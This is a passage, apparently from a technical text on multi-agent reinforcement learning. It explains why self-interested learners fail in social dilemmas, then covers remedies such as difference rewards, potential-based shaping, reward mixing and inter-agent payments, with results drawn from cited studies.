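The outcome can be worse if all ten agents run the same policy. Their only possible equilibrium is then for each to use the resource with probability 5/6. Each earns 1.5 on average, so the total is 15, the same as if the resource didn't exist.

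### How the total drops out of the learning problem

Let J_i be agent i's own expected discounted reward, and let the global objective J be the sum of all the J_i. A fully decentralised learner sees only its own reward, so it can maximise only J_i. Jiang and colleagues point out that this turns the designer's problem into a *general-sum game*, in which each player pursues its own payoff and one player's gain isn't necessarily another's loss.

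The gradient shows what each agent is missing:

$$\nabla_{\pi_i} J = \nabla_{\pi_i} J_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \nabla_{\pi_i} J_j$$

Agent i can estimate the first term from its own experience. The second term is agent i's effect on the other agents. The two terms point in the same direction when all agents share a reward, but they can point in opposite directions when each agent has its own.

In the resource game, let m be the expected number of other agents using the resource. As agent i becomes more likely to use it, its own expected reward changes at the rate 7.5 − m, and the others' combined expected reward changes at the rate −m. Agent i therefore gains from using the resource more often while m is below 7.5, but this raises the total expected reward only while m is below 3.75.

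### Why better learning is no cure

A team that finds the best joint action in the climbing game has no reason to leave it, but in the resource game a team will drift away even if it starts there, because each of the six agents on the private option can gain by switching to the resource. More data makes their Q-values more accurate, which leads them to k = 8. Joint-action learners have the same incentive to switch, even though they can see how many others use the resource.

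Optimistic learning rules help with miscoordination, but they make sense only if teammates share the learner's reward, so they do harm here. Once a distributed Q-learner has shared the resource with seven or fewer others, it permanently values the resource at 2 or more and never goes back to the private option. All ten agents end up using the resource and earn nothing.

A solution has to either change what the agents are rewarded for or give each agent a reason to expect that others will respond to its actions.

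### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

Economists call a situation a *social dilemma* when individual incentives conflict with the common interest. The standard two-player version has four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. In the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S.

Cooperation in a matrix game is a single action, but in most real tasks it is a pattern of behavior that agents must learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines cooperation and defection as kinds of policy. A *sequential social dilemma* is a game with many states in which the long-run payoffs of cooperative and defecting policies form a social dilemma.

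"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" studies pairs of independent deep Q-learners in two games. In Gathering, each agent earns 1 for every apple it collects. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, but removing the other agent lets the shooter collect apples alone. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or hits removed a rival for a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful.

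To check whether this was a dilemma, Leibo and colleagues played peaceful policies from the easy conditions and aggressive ones from the harsh conditions against each other to estimate R, P, S and T. Where the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. A capture earns a larger reward if both wolves are near the prey, and both then receive it. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behavior is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A more capable learner therefore helps when coordination is the harder skill, but can make things worse when selfish behavior is.

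Agents in Gathering became less aggressive when Leibo and colleagues let them learn from a store of experience ten times larger. This seems to contradict the claim that more data doesn't solve the problem. The suggested explanation is that extra experience helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps an agent aim it. If so, the extra data made attacks less rewarding but left the agents as self-interested as before.

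Larger groups make the problem worse because each agent bears a smaller share of the damage it does. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, show this in Commons Harvest, a game in which apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and never grow back in a patch that has been picked bare. They trained independent PPO agents with separate networks, starting with one agent and adding others up to seven, with 18 million steps at each stage. A single agent collected more than any team did. Teams of two to four still did well in all five runs. With five to seven agents, performance collapsed because the agents quickly ate all the apples and none grew back.

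The resource game has a similar threshold. Selfish choices give the best possible total with up to four agents, but with eight they give 16 out of a possible 30.

Commons Harvest also contains a coordination problem, so the collapse alone doesn't show how much of the loss is due to selfishness. A cleaner test is to keep the learning algorithm fixed and change only the reward. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this with independent PPO in a suite of social dilemmas, and individual rewards often gave lower returns than common rewards.

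### Poor results that aren't due to selfishness

*Quantum Frog* (Mankarious, 2026) compares individual and team rewards in a game where two frogs must cross an 8×8 grid of traffic. The cars move only when the frogs act. A frog receives 100 for reaching the far side, −100 for being hit, 1 for each step forward and −1 for any other step. The game ends in failure if either frog is hit.

In one condition, each frog trained its own deep Q-network on its own reward. In the other, the frogs trained with MAPPO on the sum of both rewards. The table shows how often both frogs got across, averaged over four training runs.

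| Cars | Individual reward, independent Q-networks | Team reward, MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 27.0% |
| 6 | 6.2% | 17.0% |

The gap is large, but the second condition also used a different learning algorithm, a central critic, heavier and faster traffic in training, and 300,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The experiment can't separate the effect of the team reward from the effects of these other changes.

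The details suggest that selfishness had little to do with the independent learners' poor results. With one car, a frog can cross in seven steps and loses reward for every wasted step, yet the independent learners took about 90 steps per game, so they did badly even on their individual rewards. Their success rate ranged from 10.5% to 79.0% between runs, and the best run beat MAPPO. A frog trained alone on the same individual reward crossed safely 95.2% of the time with one car. If two such frogs behaved as they did alone, both would get across at least 90% of the time. The best selfish policy, which is to rush forward, is also good for the team. Mankarious likewise blames non-stationarity for the unreliable learning.

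### When Q-learners cooperate anyway

Self-interested Q-learners sometimes cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even when cooperation isn't an equilibrium. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) works out when this happens for two agents that play repeatedly but store nothing from earlier rounds except their Q-values. It assumes a learning rate of 1, so each Q-value is the last reward for that action, and an exploration rate that approaches zero.

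Suppose both agents are defecting. Each values defection at P and cooperation at S. If only one tries cooperating, it gets S again and returns to defecting. If both try it in the same round, both get R. They then keep cooperating, because each still values defection at P. Once one of them explores by defecting, both are defecting again within a few rounds.

Which state lasts longer depends on how rare these accidents are. With softmax exploration at a low temperature τ, an agent picks an action that looks worse by Δ with probability of about e^(−Δ/τ). Leaving mutual defection takes two simultaneous accidents of size P − S, while leaving mutual cooperation takes one accident of size R − P. As τ approaches zero, the agents therefore converge to cooperation if

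$$R - P > 2(P - S)$$

and to defection if the inequality is reversed. With ε-greedy exploration, where an agent picks a random action with a fixed probability ε, the size of the apparent loss doesn't matter. One accident is always likelier than two at once, so the agents converge to defection whatever the payoffs.

This cooperation depends on inaccurate Q-values. Each agent values defection at P because its partner was also defecting the last time it defected. Defecting against a partner who now cooperates would yield T, which is more than R, so an agent with accurate Q-values would defect.

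Waltman and Kaymak then tested learning rates below 1, with exploration that faded over 500,000 rounds. The table shows how many of 50 runs ended in mutual cooperation.

| S, P, R, T | Prediction for softmax | Softmax, α = 1 | Softmax, α = 0.05 | ε-greedy, α = 1 | ε-greedy, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | Cooperate | 50 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 0, 2, 9, 10 | Cooperate | 49 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
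| 0, 2, 6, 10 | Borderline | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 6, 10 | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theory predicts behavior well at α = 1, the case it covers, but poorly at α = 0.05. At the lower value, softmax learners almost never cooperated in the second game, where the theory predicts cooperation, and ε-greedy learners nearly always cooperated in the first, where it predicts defection. A designer who relied on this effect would have to choose the exploration rule, learning rate and payoffs together.

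Cooperation is easier to sustain if agents remember the previous round, because they can then punish defection. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study such agents with ε-greedy exploration that never fades. The agents keep switching between strategies, so the paper measures the share of time they spend cooperating. One possible equilibrium is *win-stay, lose-shift*, in which an agent cooperates if both made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. An agent that deviates by defecting then gains T once, but both agents defect in the next round.

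Meylahn and Schäfer compare how easily fluctuations in Q-values can dislodge this equilibrium and permanent defection. By this rule of thumb, cooperation dominates when the discount factor is above

$$\gamma_c = \frac{2(T + P - R - S)}{(1-\epsilon)\,\big[\,2(R-P) - \epsilon\,(R+T-P-S)\,\big]}$$

With T = 1, P = 0.1, S = 0 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.54 if R is 0.8 and 0.85 if R is 0.7. If R is 0.6, the threshold exceeds 1, so no discount factor is high enough. They tested the rule in simulations of 200 million rounds, covering 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. The rule scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and always guessing the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

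The global objective counts only the agents' own rewards, so it leaves out any harm to other people. Meylahn and Schäfer's work is motivated by pricing algorithms, where cooperation between sellers means higher prices for their customers.

### Learning to cooperate within an episode

More recently, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got self-interested agents to cooperate by varying their training partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, they trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Each agent was a recurrent neural network that could use the whole history of the episode and learned only from its own reward.

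Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a partner that followed a fixed random rule. The rule set the partner's probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had. Agents trained this way converged to mutual cooperation under both learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried, one of which was a standard actor-critic method.

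They trace the cooperation to three steps, which they also reproduced separately:

1. Varied partners teach an agent to work out during an episode whom it is facing and adjust its play, without any change to its network weights.
2. An agent that adjusts in this way is open to *extortion*. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of it learned to reward and punish it into cooperating, while keeping the larger share of the payoff for itself.
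3. When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Training then reinforces the more cooperative play.

Cooperation required both a variety of partners and uncertainty about who each partner was. Agents that trained only against other learners ended up defecting against each other. So did agents that were told who their partner was and therefore did not have to work it out from the partner's behavior.

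These agents are as selfish as the ones that settle at k = 8. They cooperate because defecting against a partner who adapts during the episode lowers their own reward, so the result doesn't contradict the one from the resource game, where each round is independent. Their cooperation does require repeated play, memory and a training pool that someone has to assemble. The third step was also unreliable with the actor-critic method. Two extorting agents at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs later fell back into defection.

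Weis and colleagues tested only two agents, and larger groups may be harder. In a two-player game, an agent can punish a defector by defecting in return. But in a repeated version of the resource game, an agent that punished overuse by joining in would lower the reward of every user, including those entitled to use the resource.

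## How can rewards be designed so that self-interested learning serves the whole?

A designer who sets the rewards doesn't have to rely on agents punishing each other, but the two obvious choices both have drawbacks. If a large team shares one reward, an agent can hardly tell whether its own action helped. An agent rewarded individually may learn to act at the others' expense.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) gives an example of the second drawback. Two simulated chefs cook together, but only one, the supplier, can provide ingredients. The chefs learned to cooperate when they shared the credit for intermediate steps. When the same credit went only to the chef who performed each step, the return fell to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The total reward for any given behavior was the same in both versions. The supplier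 stopped supplying because it no longer shared the credit for what its partner did with the ingredients.

### Alignment and learnability

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer expressed this trade-off as two criteria in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). Here, z_i is what agent i does, z_{−i} is what the other agents do, G is the global result and g_i is agent i's reward.

A reward is *aligned* (their word is "factored") if any change that agent i makes alone moves g_i and G in the same direction:

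$$\operatorname{sgn}\big[g_i(z_i,z_{-i}) - g_i(z'_i,z_{-i})\big] = \operatorname{sgn}\big[G(z_i,z_{-i}) - G(z'_i,z_{-i})\big]$$

for every z_i, z′_i and z_{−i}.

*Learnability* is a signal-to-noise ratio. It compares how much the reward changes when agent i acts differently with how much it changes when the others do:

$$\Lambda_i(g_i) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z'_i}\,\big|g_i(z'_i,z_{-i}) - g_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{z'_{-i}}\,\big|g_i(z_i,z'_{-i}) - g_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big|}$$

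A shared reward is aligned by definition, since g_i = G, but Matignon and colleagues note that it often has low learnability. A purely individual reward can be highly learnable but poorly aligned.

The definition of alignment has to consider changes to one agent's action at a time, because each learner looks for changes that help itself rather than everybody. A weaker condition would require only that G rise whenever every agent's reward rises. Wolpert and Tumer point out that rush-hour traffic meets this condition if G is the sum of the drivers' rewards, and the drivers still end up in a jam.

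In general, no reward can be both perfectly aligned with the team's objective G and perfectly learnable. Suppose agent i picks a number x, the rest of the team picks y, and G = xy. A perfectly learnable reward would depend only on x. But raising x helps the team when y is positive and hurts it when y is negative, so no reward based on x alone can be aligned in both cases.

### The difference reward

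The *difference reward* keeps full alignment and removes much of the noise. It is the global result minus what the result would have been if agent i had been absent or had taken some default action c_i:

$$D_i(z) = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i})$$

Wolpert and Tumer call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

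The proof of alignment takes one line. Suppose agent i switches from z′_i to z_i while everyone else stays put. The subtracted term doesn't contain agent i's action, so it cancels:

$$D_i(z_i,z_{-i}) - D_i(z'_i,z_{-i}) = G(z_i,z_{-i}) - G(z'_i,z_{-i})$$

With difference rewards, when an agent changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the global result, G. In a game with one state, difference rewards therefore create a potential game whose potential is G. Gradient learners then all optimize G, the designer's objective, even if their original rewards led them to optimize something else.

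In the resource game with ten agents, k users produce a total of G(k) = 15 + 8.5k − k². Take the private option as the default. An agent that uses the resource then receives

$$D_i = G(k) - G(k-1) = 9.5 - 2k$$

and an agent that takes the private option receives 0. With four users, each gets 1.5, so nobody leaves. A fifth user would get −0.5, so nobody joins. Learning stops at k = 4, where the total is 33, instead of k = 8, where it is 19.

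With four users, each earns 6 from the resource, gives up 1.5 from the private option, and reduces the other three users' earnings by 1 each. The difference reward subtracts the harm each agent does to the others, which gives 6 − 1.5 − 3 = 1.5.

If the default is to be absent altogether, a user receives 11 − 2k and everyone else receives 1.5. This changes the numbers but not the comparison between the two actions, so the outcome is the same. The default can still affect how noisy the reward is.

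Difference rewards help most in large systems. Suppose a hundred separate groups each play the resource game, and the designer wants the highest grand total. While all 1,000 agents choose at random, one agent's use of the resource lowers the grand total by 1.5 on average. The combined results of the other 99 groups vary from round to round with a standard deviation of about 41. An agent that receives the grand total must therefore try each action about 1,500 times before the standard error of its comparison falls to 1.5. An agent that receives the difference reward needs only about four tries of each action, because that reward removes the other groups' results.

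Wolpert and Tumer derive the general version of this for small changes:

$$\frac{\lambda_i(D_i)}{\lambda_i(G)} = \frac{\big\|\partial_{z_{-i}} G(z_i,z_{-i})\big\|}{\big\|\partial_{z_{-i}} G(z_i,z_{-i}) - \partial_{z_{-i}} G(c_i,z_{-i})\big\|}$$

Here λ_i is learnability measured with gradients. The numerator is how strongly the other agents affect G, and the denominator is how much of their influence remains after the subtraction. The gain is large when most of the other agents' effect on G doesn't depend on what agent i does, and small when the agents' effects depend heavily on one another.

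### What alignment leaves unsolved

An aligned reward ensures that no agent gains by making the total worse, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents find the best joint action. In the climbing game, the reward is already aligned because both agents share it, and difference rewards don't help. With c as the default action, they lower agent 1's average rewards for a, b and c against a random partner from −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 to −8, −7.33 and 0. All three fall by the same amount, so c still looks best and a still looks worst.

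This holds whenever teammates choose without knowing agent i's action. The subtracted term then has the same average for each of agent i's actions, so the difference reward removes noise without changing how the actions rank, which also means it can't break ties. Matignon and colleagues write that Wolpert and Tumer's approach is meant to avoid the problem of choosing among equally good equilibria, but in the penalty game both (a, a) and (c, c) remain equilibria under difference rewards, and one agent can still choose a while the other chooses c.

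The proof holds only if the subtracted term is independent of everything agent i does, which is harder to ensure in tasks with many steps. Wolpert and Tumer ensure it by fixing every part of the system's history that agent i influences, including later states. Many applications instead compute a difference reward at each step from the current state, which agent i's earlier actions have influenced. A firefighting agent could then, in principle, earn more by letting a fire grow first, because a bigger fire leaves more burning to prevent.

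### From bars to air traffic

Wolpert and Tumer tested rewards on a version of economist Brian Arthur's *El Farol bar problem*, a congestion game. Each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors contributes x·e^(−x/6) to the total, and this contribution is highest with six visitors.

If the visitors on a night split its value equally, each of x visitors gets e^(−x/6) and does best on the emptiest night. The equilibrium is therefore an even split of 24 visitors per night, for a total of about 3.1. The best total is about 13.2, with six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Under difference rewards, the even split is unstable because each agent gets −0.058 where it is and would get −0.052 by joining another night. At this level of crowding, each extra visitor reduces a night's value by less than the one before. The best arrangement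 is an equilibrium under difference rewards, since an agent on the packed night gets almost 0 and would get −0.027 by becoming the seventh visitor on a good night.

They also report that, in an experiment on routing data packets, routers that learned from approximate difference rewards achieved significantly higher throughput than routers that always knew the shortest path. In some of the networks tested, adding a link made selfish routing slower for everyone (Braess's paradox), but the learned routing avoided this slowdown.

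The best-documented early application is air traffic. In *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, Tumer and Agogino (2007) used FACET, a simulator that NASA and the US aviation authority use. They placed an agent at each of 20 navigation points to set the required spacing between aircraft passing it. Each agent learned with a one-state Q-learning rule. Of 300 aircraft, 200 passed through one congested area and 100 through another. The global result was the negative of a penalty for lateness and for exceeding the official capacity of a sector of airspace.

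Computing an exact difference reward here takes 21 simulator runs per learning step, one for the real result and one for each of the 20 agents. Tumer and Agogino therefore also tried two estimates that need only the real run. The scores are averages over 30 trials, and closer to zero is better.

| Reward | Simulator runs | Learning steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, no learning | 2,100 | – | −639.0 |
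| Global reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Estimate 1 | 2,100 | 2,100 | −234.4 |
| Estimate 2 | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |

For the same number of simulator runs, the better estimate cut the penalty by 44% compared with the global reward. Even agents that learned from the exact version for only 100 steps beat agents that learned from the global reward for 21 times as long. The ranking of the methods stayed broadly similar with 50 agents. In a later study, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino also let agents delay departures and reroute aircraft. They report up to 80% less congestion than with a global reward.

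Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, used alignment and learnability to choose between rewards before training any agents. They tested this on a team of simulated rovers whose movements didn't always go as intended. In the harder, changing version of the task, their method selected good rewards about a hundred times faster than full simulations. It also helped them design rewards that suited what the rovers could observe.

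These comparisons are old and use simple learners. In a recent one, *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) changed the reward while keeping a modern algorithm, MAPPO, fixed. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft were trained to contain a fire on a 64×64 grid, with eight random seeds per reward. The score measures how much burned, so lower is better.

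| Reward | Standard rules | Two rules changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local, for treating cells at or next to the fire | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The rule changes made ground crews carry their own water and let firebreaks start from burned ground. Under both sets of rules, the difference reward gave better results in every pair of runs with the same seed. It outperformed the local reward because the local reward also credits redundant work, such as two agents treating the same cell. Agents trained on credit that a central critic learned from experience did no better than agents trained on the shared reward.

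Moghaddasi computed the difference reward by replaying a single step without one agent's contribution. A firebreak therefore earns no immediate reward for the burning it prevents ten steps later, and the alignment proof doesn't cover the whole episode. The large gain suggests that a partly aligned reward can be much better than a fully aligned but noisy one.

The replay also had to use the same random events as the real step. With a fresh random draw, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times larger, and 47% of the values were negative, even though fighting the fire can't make it spread in this simulator. The difference between two noisy outcomes can be noisier than either one, so a designer who can't repeat the random events may lose the main benefit of the difference reward.

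### Who computes the counterfactual?

Computing a difference reward requires working out what would have happened if the agent had not acted as it did. In some systems an agent can do this alone. In the bar problem, the terms for all the other nights cancel, so an agent needs only the formula and the attendance on the night it chose. An agent in the resource game needs only k. The difference reward here takes less information to compute than the global reward, which requires adding up everyone's results.

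Difference evaluations are harder to calculate in most systems. Colby, Curran and colleagues point out in *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Knowledge* that the exact calculation requires global knowledge. Either a simulator has to rerun from the same moment, or someone has to know the formula for G and observe what all the agents did. The agents can still learn their own values and choose their own actions, but a centre computes their rewards.

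*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that the distribution of a team's reward doesn't determine any one agent's contribution, since two teams can have identical rewards while a different agent is responsible in each. To work out its contribution, an agent has to combine the shared reward with a record of its own actions.

Tumer and Agogino's estimates do this. Their global result is a known penalty function P applied to aircraft counts n, and only the counts require the simulator. Each agent keeps a table of the average count that followed each of its own actions. The better of the two estimates is

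$$D_i \approx P(n) - P\big(n - \mathbb{E}[n \mid z_i] + \mathbb{E}[n]\big)$$

Suppose a sector holds 30 aircraft. It has averaged 28 when the agent chose its current action and 25 overall. The agent estimates that without its choice there would have been 30 − 28 + 25 = 27 aircraft, and its reward is the difference between the penalties for 30 and for 27. This works because each aircraft usually passes only one agent, so the agents' combined effect on the counts is roughly the sum of their separate effects. If two agents' choices reinforced each other, the estimate would be unreliable.

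Other approximations deal with particular weaknesses:

- In CLEAN (HolmesParker and colleagues, 2014), every agent always takes the action that it currently rates highest, so nobody's exploration disturbs the others. The agents explore by calculation, using the formula for G to work out what another action would have earned.
- When no formula is available, each agent can learn its own estimate of G and calculate with that, as Colby and colleagues did in 2015.
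- D++ (Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2016) handles tasks that take several agents at once. If moving a boulder takes three robots and only one has arrived, removing it changes nothing, so its difference reward is zero. D++ adds imaginary copies of the robot and measures how much the result would improve, which rewards the first robot for turning up.

Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003) take a different route in *All Learning Is Local*. Their agents see only the global reward and their own situation. Each agent assumes that the global reward g_t is the sum of a part r that depends on its own state and a part b_t that comes from everyone else and drifts over time:

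$$g_t = r(s_t) + b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + \text{noise}$$

A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, estimates both parts, and the agent learns from r alone. If the global reward has stayed around 100 and rises to 103 whenever the agent enters a certain state, the filter gradually assigns that state a reward of about 3, even if the base level later drifts to 80.

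This method needs a centre to supply the global reward, but not to compute a counterfactual. It assumes that the global reward is the sum of the agent's part and the others' part. It should work best when teammates change slowly compared with the agent's own movements. If they react to what the agent does, part of their reaction ends up in r.

### Shaping rewards with hints

Designers also add hints to a reward, such as a small bonus for moving towards a goal. A careless hint can change what the best policy is. An agent that gets a bonus each time it approaches the goal may learn to walk back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form that is safe for a single agent, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

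$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. (This potential is a function that the designer makes up. It isn't the potential of a potential game.) Over a whole episode the hints cancel in pairs, and what remains is −Φ(s_0), provided that the potential is zero when the episode ends. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

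Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several learners in 2011. Each agent i may have its own potential Φ_i. Whatever the other agents do, shaping shifts the expected return of all agent i's policies by the same amount, −Φ_i(s_0), so its best responses don't change, and neither do the Nash equilibria.

Potential-based hints therefore can't solve a social dilemma. Having eight users is still an equilibrium of the resource game, whatever potentials the designer picks. But the hints can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because they influence what agents try early on.

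In Boutilier's game, agents choose between a safe route and a better route that punishes mismatched actions. Suppose the first state of the better route has a potential of 20 and all other states have 0, with γ = 0.9. An agent then gains 18 for entering that state and loses 20 for leaving it one step later, a loss worth 18 after discounting. The two cancel, but an agent that hasn't yet learned about the loss responds only to the gain. It visits the better route more often, which gives the pair more chances to find matching actions. Adding the same potential to the safe route would make them less likely to find the better one, so a designer needs some idea of where the good equilibrium lies.

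Shaping rewards can be combined with difference rewards. The difference reward makes the best joint action an equilibrium, and the shaping reward can steer the agents towards it.

### Mixing own and team reward

A simpler remedy gives each agent a weighted mixture of its own reward and the team's. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, write it as

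$$r_i^{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\, r_i + \lambda\, SW(r_1,\dots,r_N)$$

where SW is a measure of the team's welfare, usually the sum of everyone's rewards, and λ is the weight on it. With λ = 0 the agents are selfish, and with λ = 1 they share one reward.

In the resource game, becoming the k-th user changes an agent's own reward by 8.5 − k and the sum by 9.5 − 2k. The weight then determines where learning stops:

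| Weight λ on the sum | Agents using the resource | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 33 |

A moderate weight λ on the welfare term gets most of the benefit, but the best result needs λ above 0.875. Using the average instead of the sum makes the welfare term ten times smaller, so λ then has to exceed 0.986. The same λ can therefore have very different effects in two papers that define the welfare term differently.

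OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, controlled five heroes and blended each hero's own reward with the team's average. OpenAI called the weight on the average "team spirit" and raised it from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, each hero learned basic skills from its own reward, which was less noisy, and later the heroes learned to make sacrifices for the team. This schedule trades learnability for alignment as the agents improve. Wolpert and Tumer had similarly recommended in 1999 putting more emphasis on alignment as the agents get close to an equilibrium.

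Mixing doesn't solve credit assignment, because the team part is as noisy as any shared reward. Ivanov and colleagues respond by learning the two parts separately. The expected value of the mixture is the same mixture of the two expected values,

$$V_i^{\text{mix}}(s) = (1-\lambda)\,V_i(s) + \lambda\,V^{SW}(s)$$

so an agent can estimate its own value alone and leave the team's value to a method with centralised training that handles credit assignment, and then combine the two when it acts.

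They also kept some selfishness because their fully social agents sometimes directed all of the reward to a single agent, while agents with some weight on their own reward did not sacrifice it in this way. In some cases the less social agents also earned a higher total. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) reports the more usual pattern in a task where agents collect resources. Over ten seeds, giving every agent the average reward produced the highest total, while individual rewards produced the lowest total but a more even split.

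The imbalance can be extreme. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trained groups of five in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow for everyone only if someone cleans a river. Agents whose rewards took account of what the others actually earned produced the highest totals, but the poorest agent earned nothing for the whole run. Agents that couldn't observe the others' rewards produced less in total, but their poorest member earned about 83. A designer whose objective is only the sum of earnings would prefer the first group. A designer who finds that wrong needs to change the objective, because aligning rewards more closely with the sum would only pursue the same sum more effectively.

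### Payments between agents

Agents can also change each other's rewards by paying one another. Willis and colleagues measure how much of their rewards agents must share before selfish learning stops causing harm. Suppose every agent in the resource game keeps a share s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the other nine. A fifth user gains 3.5 and costs the others 4, so it stays out only if

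$$3.5\,s < \tfrac{4}{9}(1-s)$$

which means that s must be below about 11%. The agents have to pool nearly everything. (This is the mixture with the average reward in another form, and 11% corresponds to λ = 0.986.)

If all ten agents pool all their earnings, each ends up with 3.3, compared with 2 or 1.5 at the selfish equilibrium. But each would gain even more by keeping its own earnings while the others shared theirs, so someone has to enforce the transfers.

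Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes (2008), in *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, use more targeted payments. Their agents are the parts of a task, such as "leave the left room" or "reach the goal", which take turns controlling one vehicle. A parent agent hands control to a child agent for a subtask. The child pays the parent a bid equal to the total reward that it expects to earn. When it finishes, the parent pays it a subsidy that depends on the state e in which it leaves the world:

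$$\text{subsidy}(e) = V_{\text{parent}}(e) - \min_{e'} V_{\text{parent}}(e')$$

The subsidy works like a difference reward with the worst possible exit as the default. It adds the child's effect on the rest of the task to the child's own reward. If the subsidy is larger than necessary, the child expects a higher reward and bids more, so the surplus returns to the parent.

They tested this on a vehicle that starts with five units of fuel in a room with two exits. It can refuel only in that room, and moving with an empty tank adds a penalty of 10 per step. A child agent that cares only about leaving the room takes the nearer exit without refuelling, and the whole trip earns −50. The best plan is to refuel and take the other exit, which earns 3. With subsidies, the agents learned this plan. The subsidies hadn't settled at their exact values, but they were accurate enough to change the child's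 choice.

On a larger taxi task with 5,500 states, the method did no better than one without subsidies and learned more slowly. Schultink and colleagues believe the selfish and best policies barely differ in that task, making it a poor test. They have no proof that the payments converge to the right values. They also programmed every agent to bid its true expected value, so the experiments don't show what would happen if agents learned to bid in their own interest.

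Agents can also learn how to reward one another. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang and colleagues give every agent a second network that sets how much to reward each of the others for their actions. The recipients learn from these rewards plus their own. The giver adjusts the rewards it gives according to how the recipients' next learning step changes the giver's own return. An agent can thus learn to reward another for an action that lowers the other's own reward but raises the giver's return. However, to predict how a reward will change a recipient's policy, the giver needs to know or estimate how the recipient learns, which is difficult when agents exchange no parameters.

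### Can agents learn their own shaping?

All of these remedies need something from outside the agent, such as a counterfactual, a well-chosen potential, the team's reward or a payment. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tested whether each agent can instead learn a useful extra reward from its own observations. In the method, DMARL-RSA, each agent has an additional network that outputs a bonus at every step. Akella compared it with independent PPO and MAPPO, which uses a central critic, on Simple Spread, a task in which three agents try to cover three landmarks. Each method trained for 5,000 episodes with three seeds.

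| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 ± 0.87 | 0.273 |
| Independent PPO | −23.19 ± 0.96 | 0.960 |
| DMARL-RSA | −24.20 ± 0.09 | 0.888 |

Akella concludes that learned shaping can't overcome the limits of decentralised learning and that central coordination is necessary. The evidence doesn't support such a broad claim, and there are also problems with the numbers.

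The task's reward, as Akella states it, has only negative terms, for distance and collisions, so no team can score above zero under it. MAPPO's score of 1.92 must therefore include something else, presumably the bonuses Akella added for approaching and covering landmarks. MAPPO's returns at the start of training also ranged from about −20 to +19 between seeds, so at least one practically untrained team scored far higher than the trained teams did on average. And the method with the best score covered the fewest landmarks. Akella interprets this as a sophisticated strategy for reducing total distance, but a simpler explanation is that the scores don't measure the same thing for all methods.

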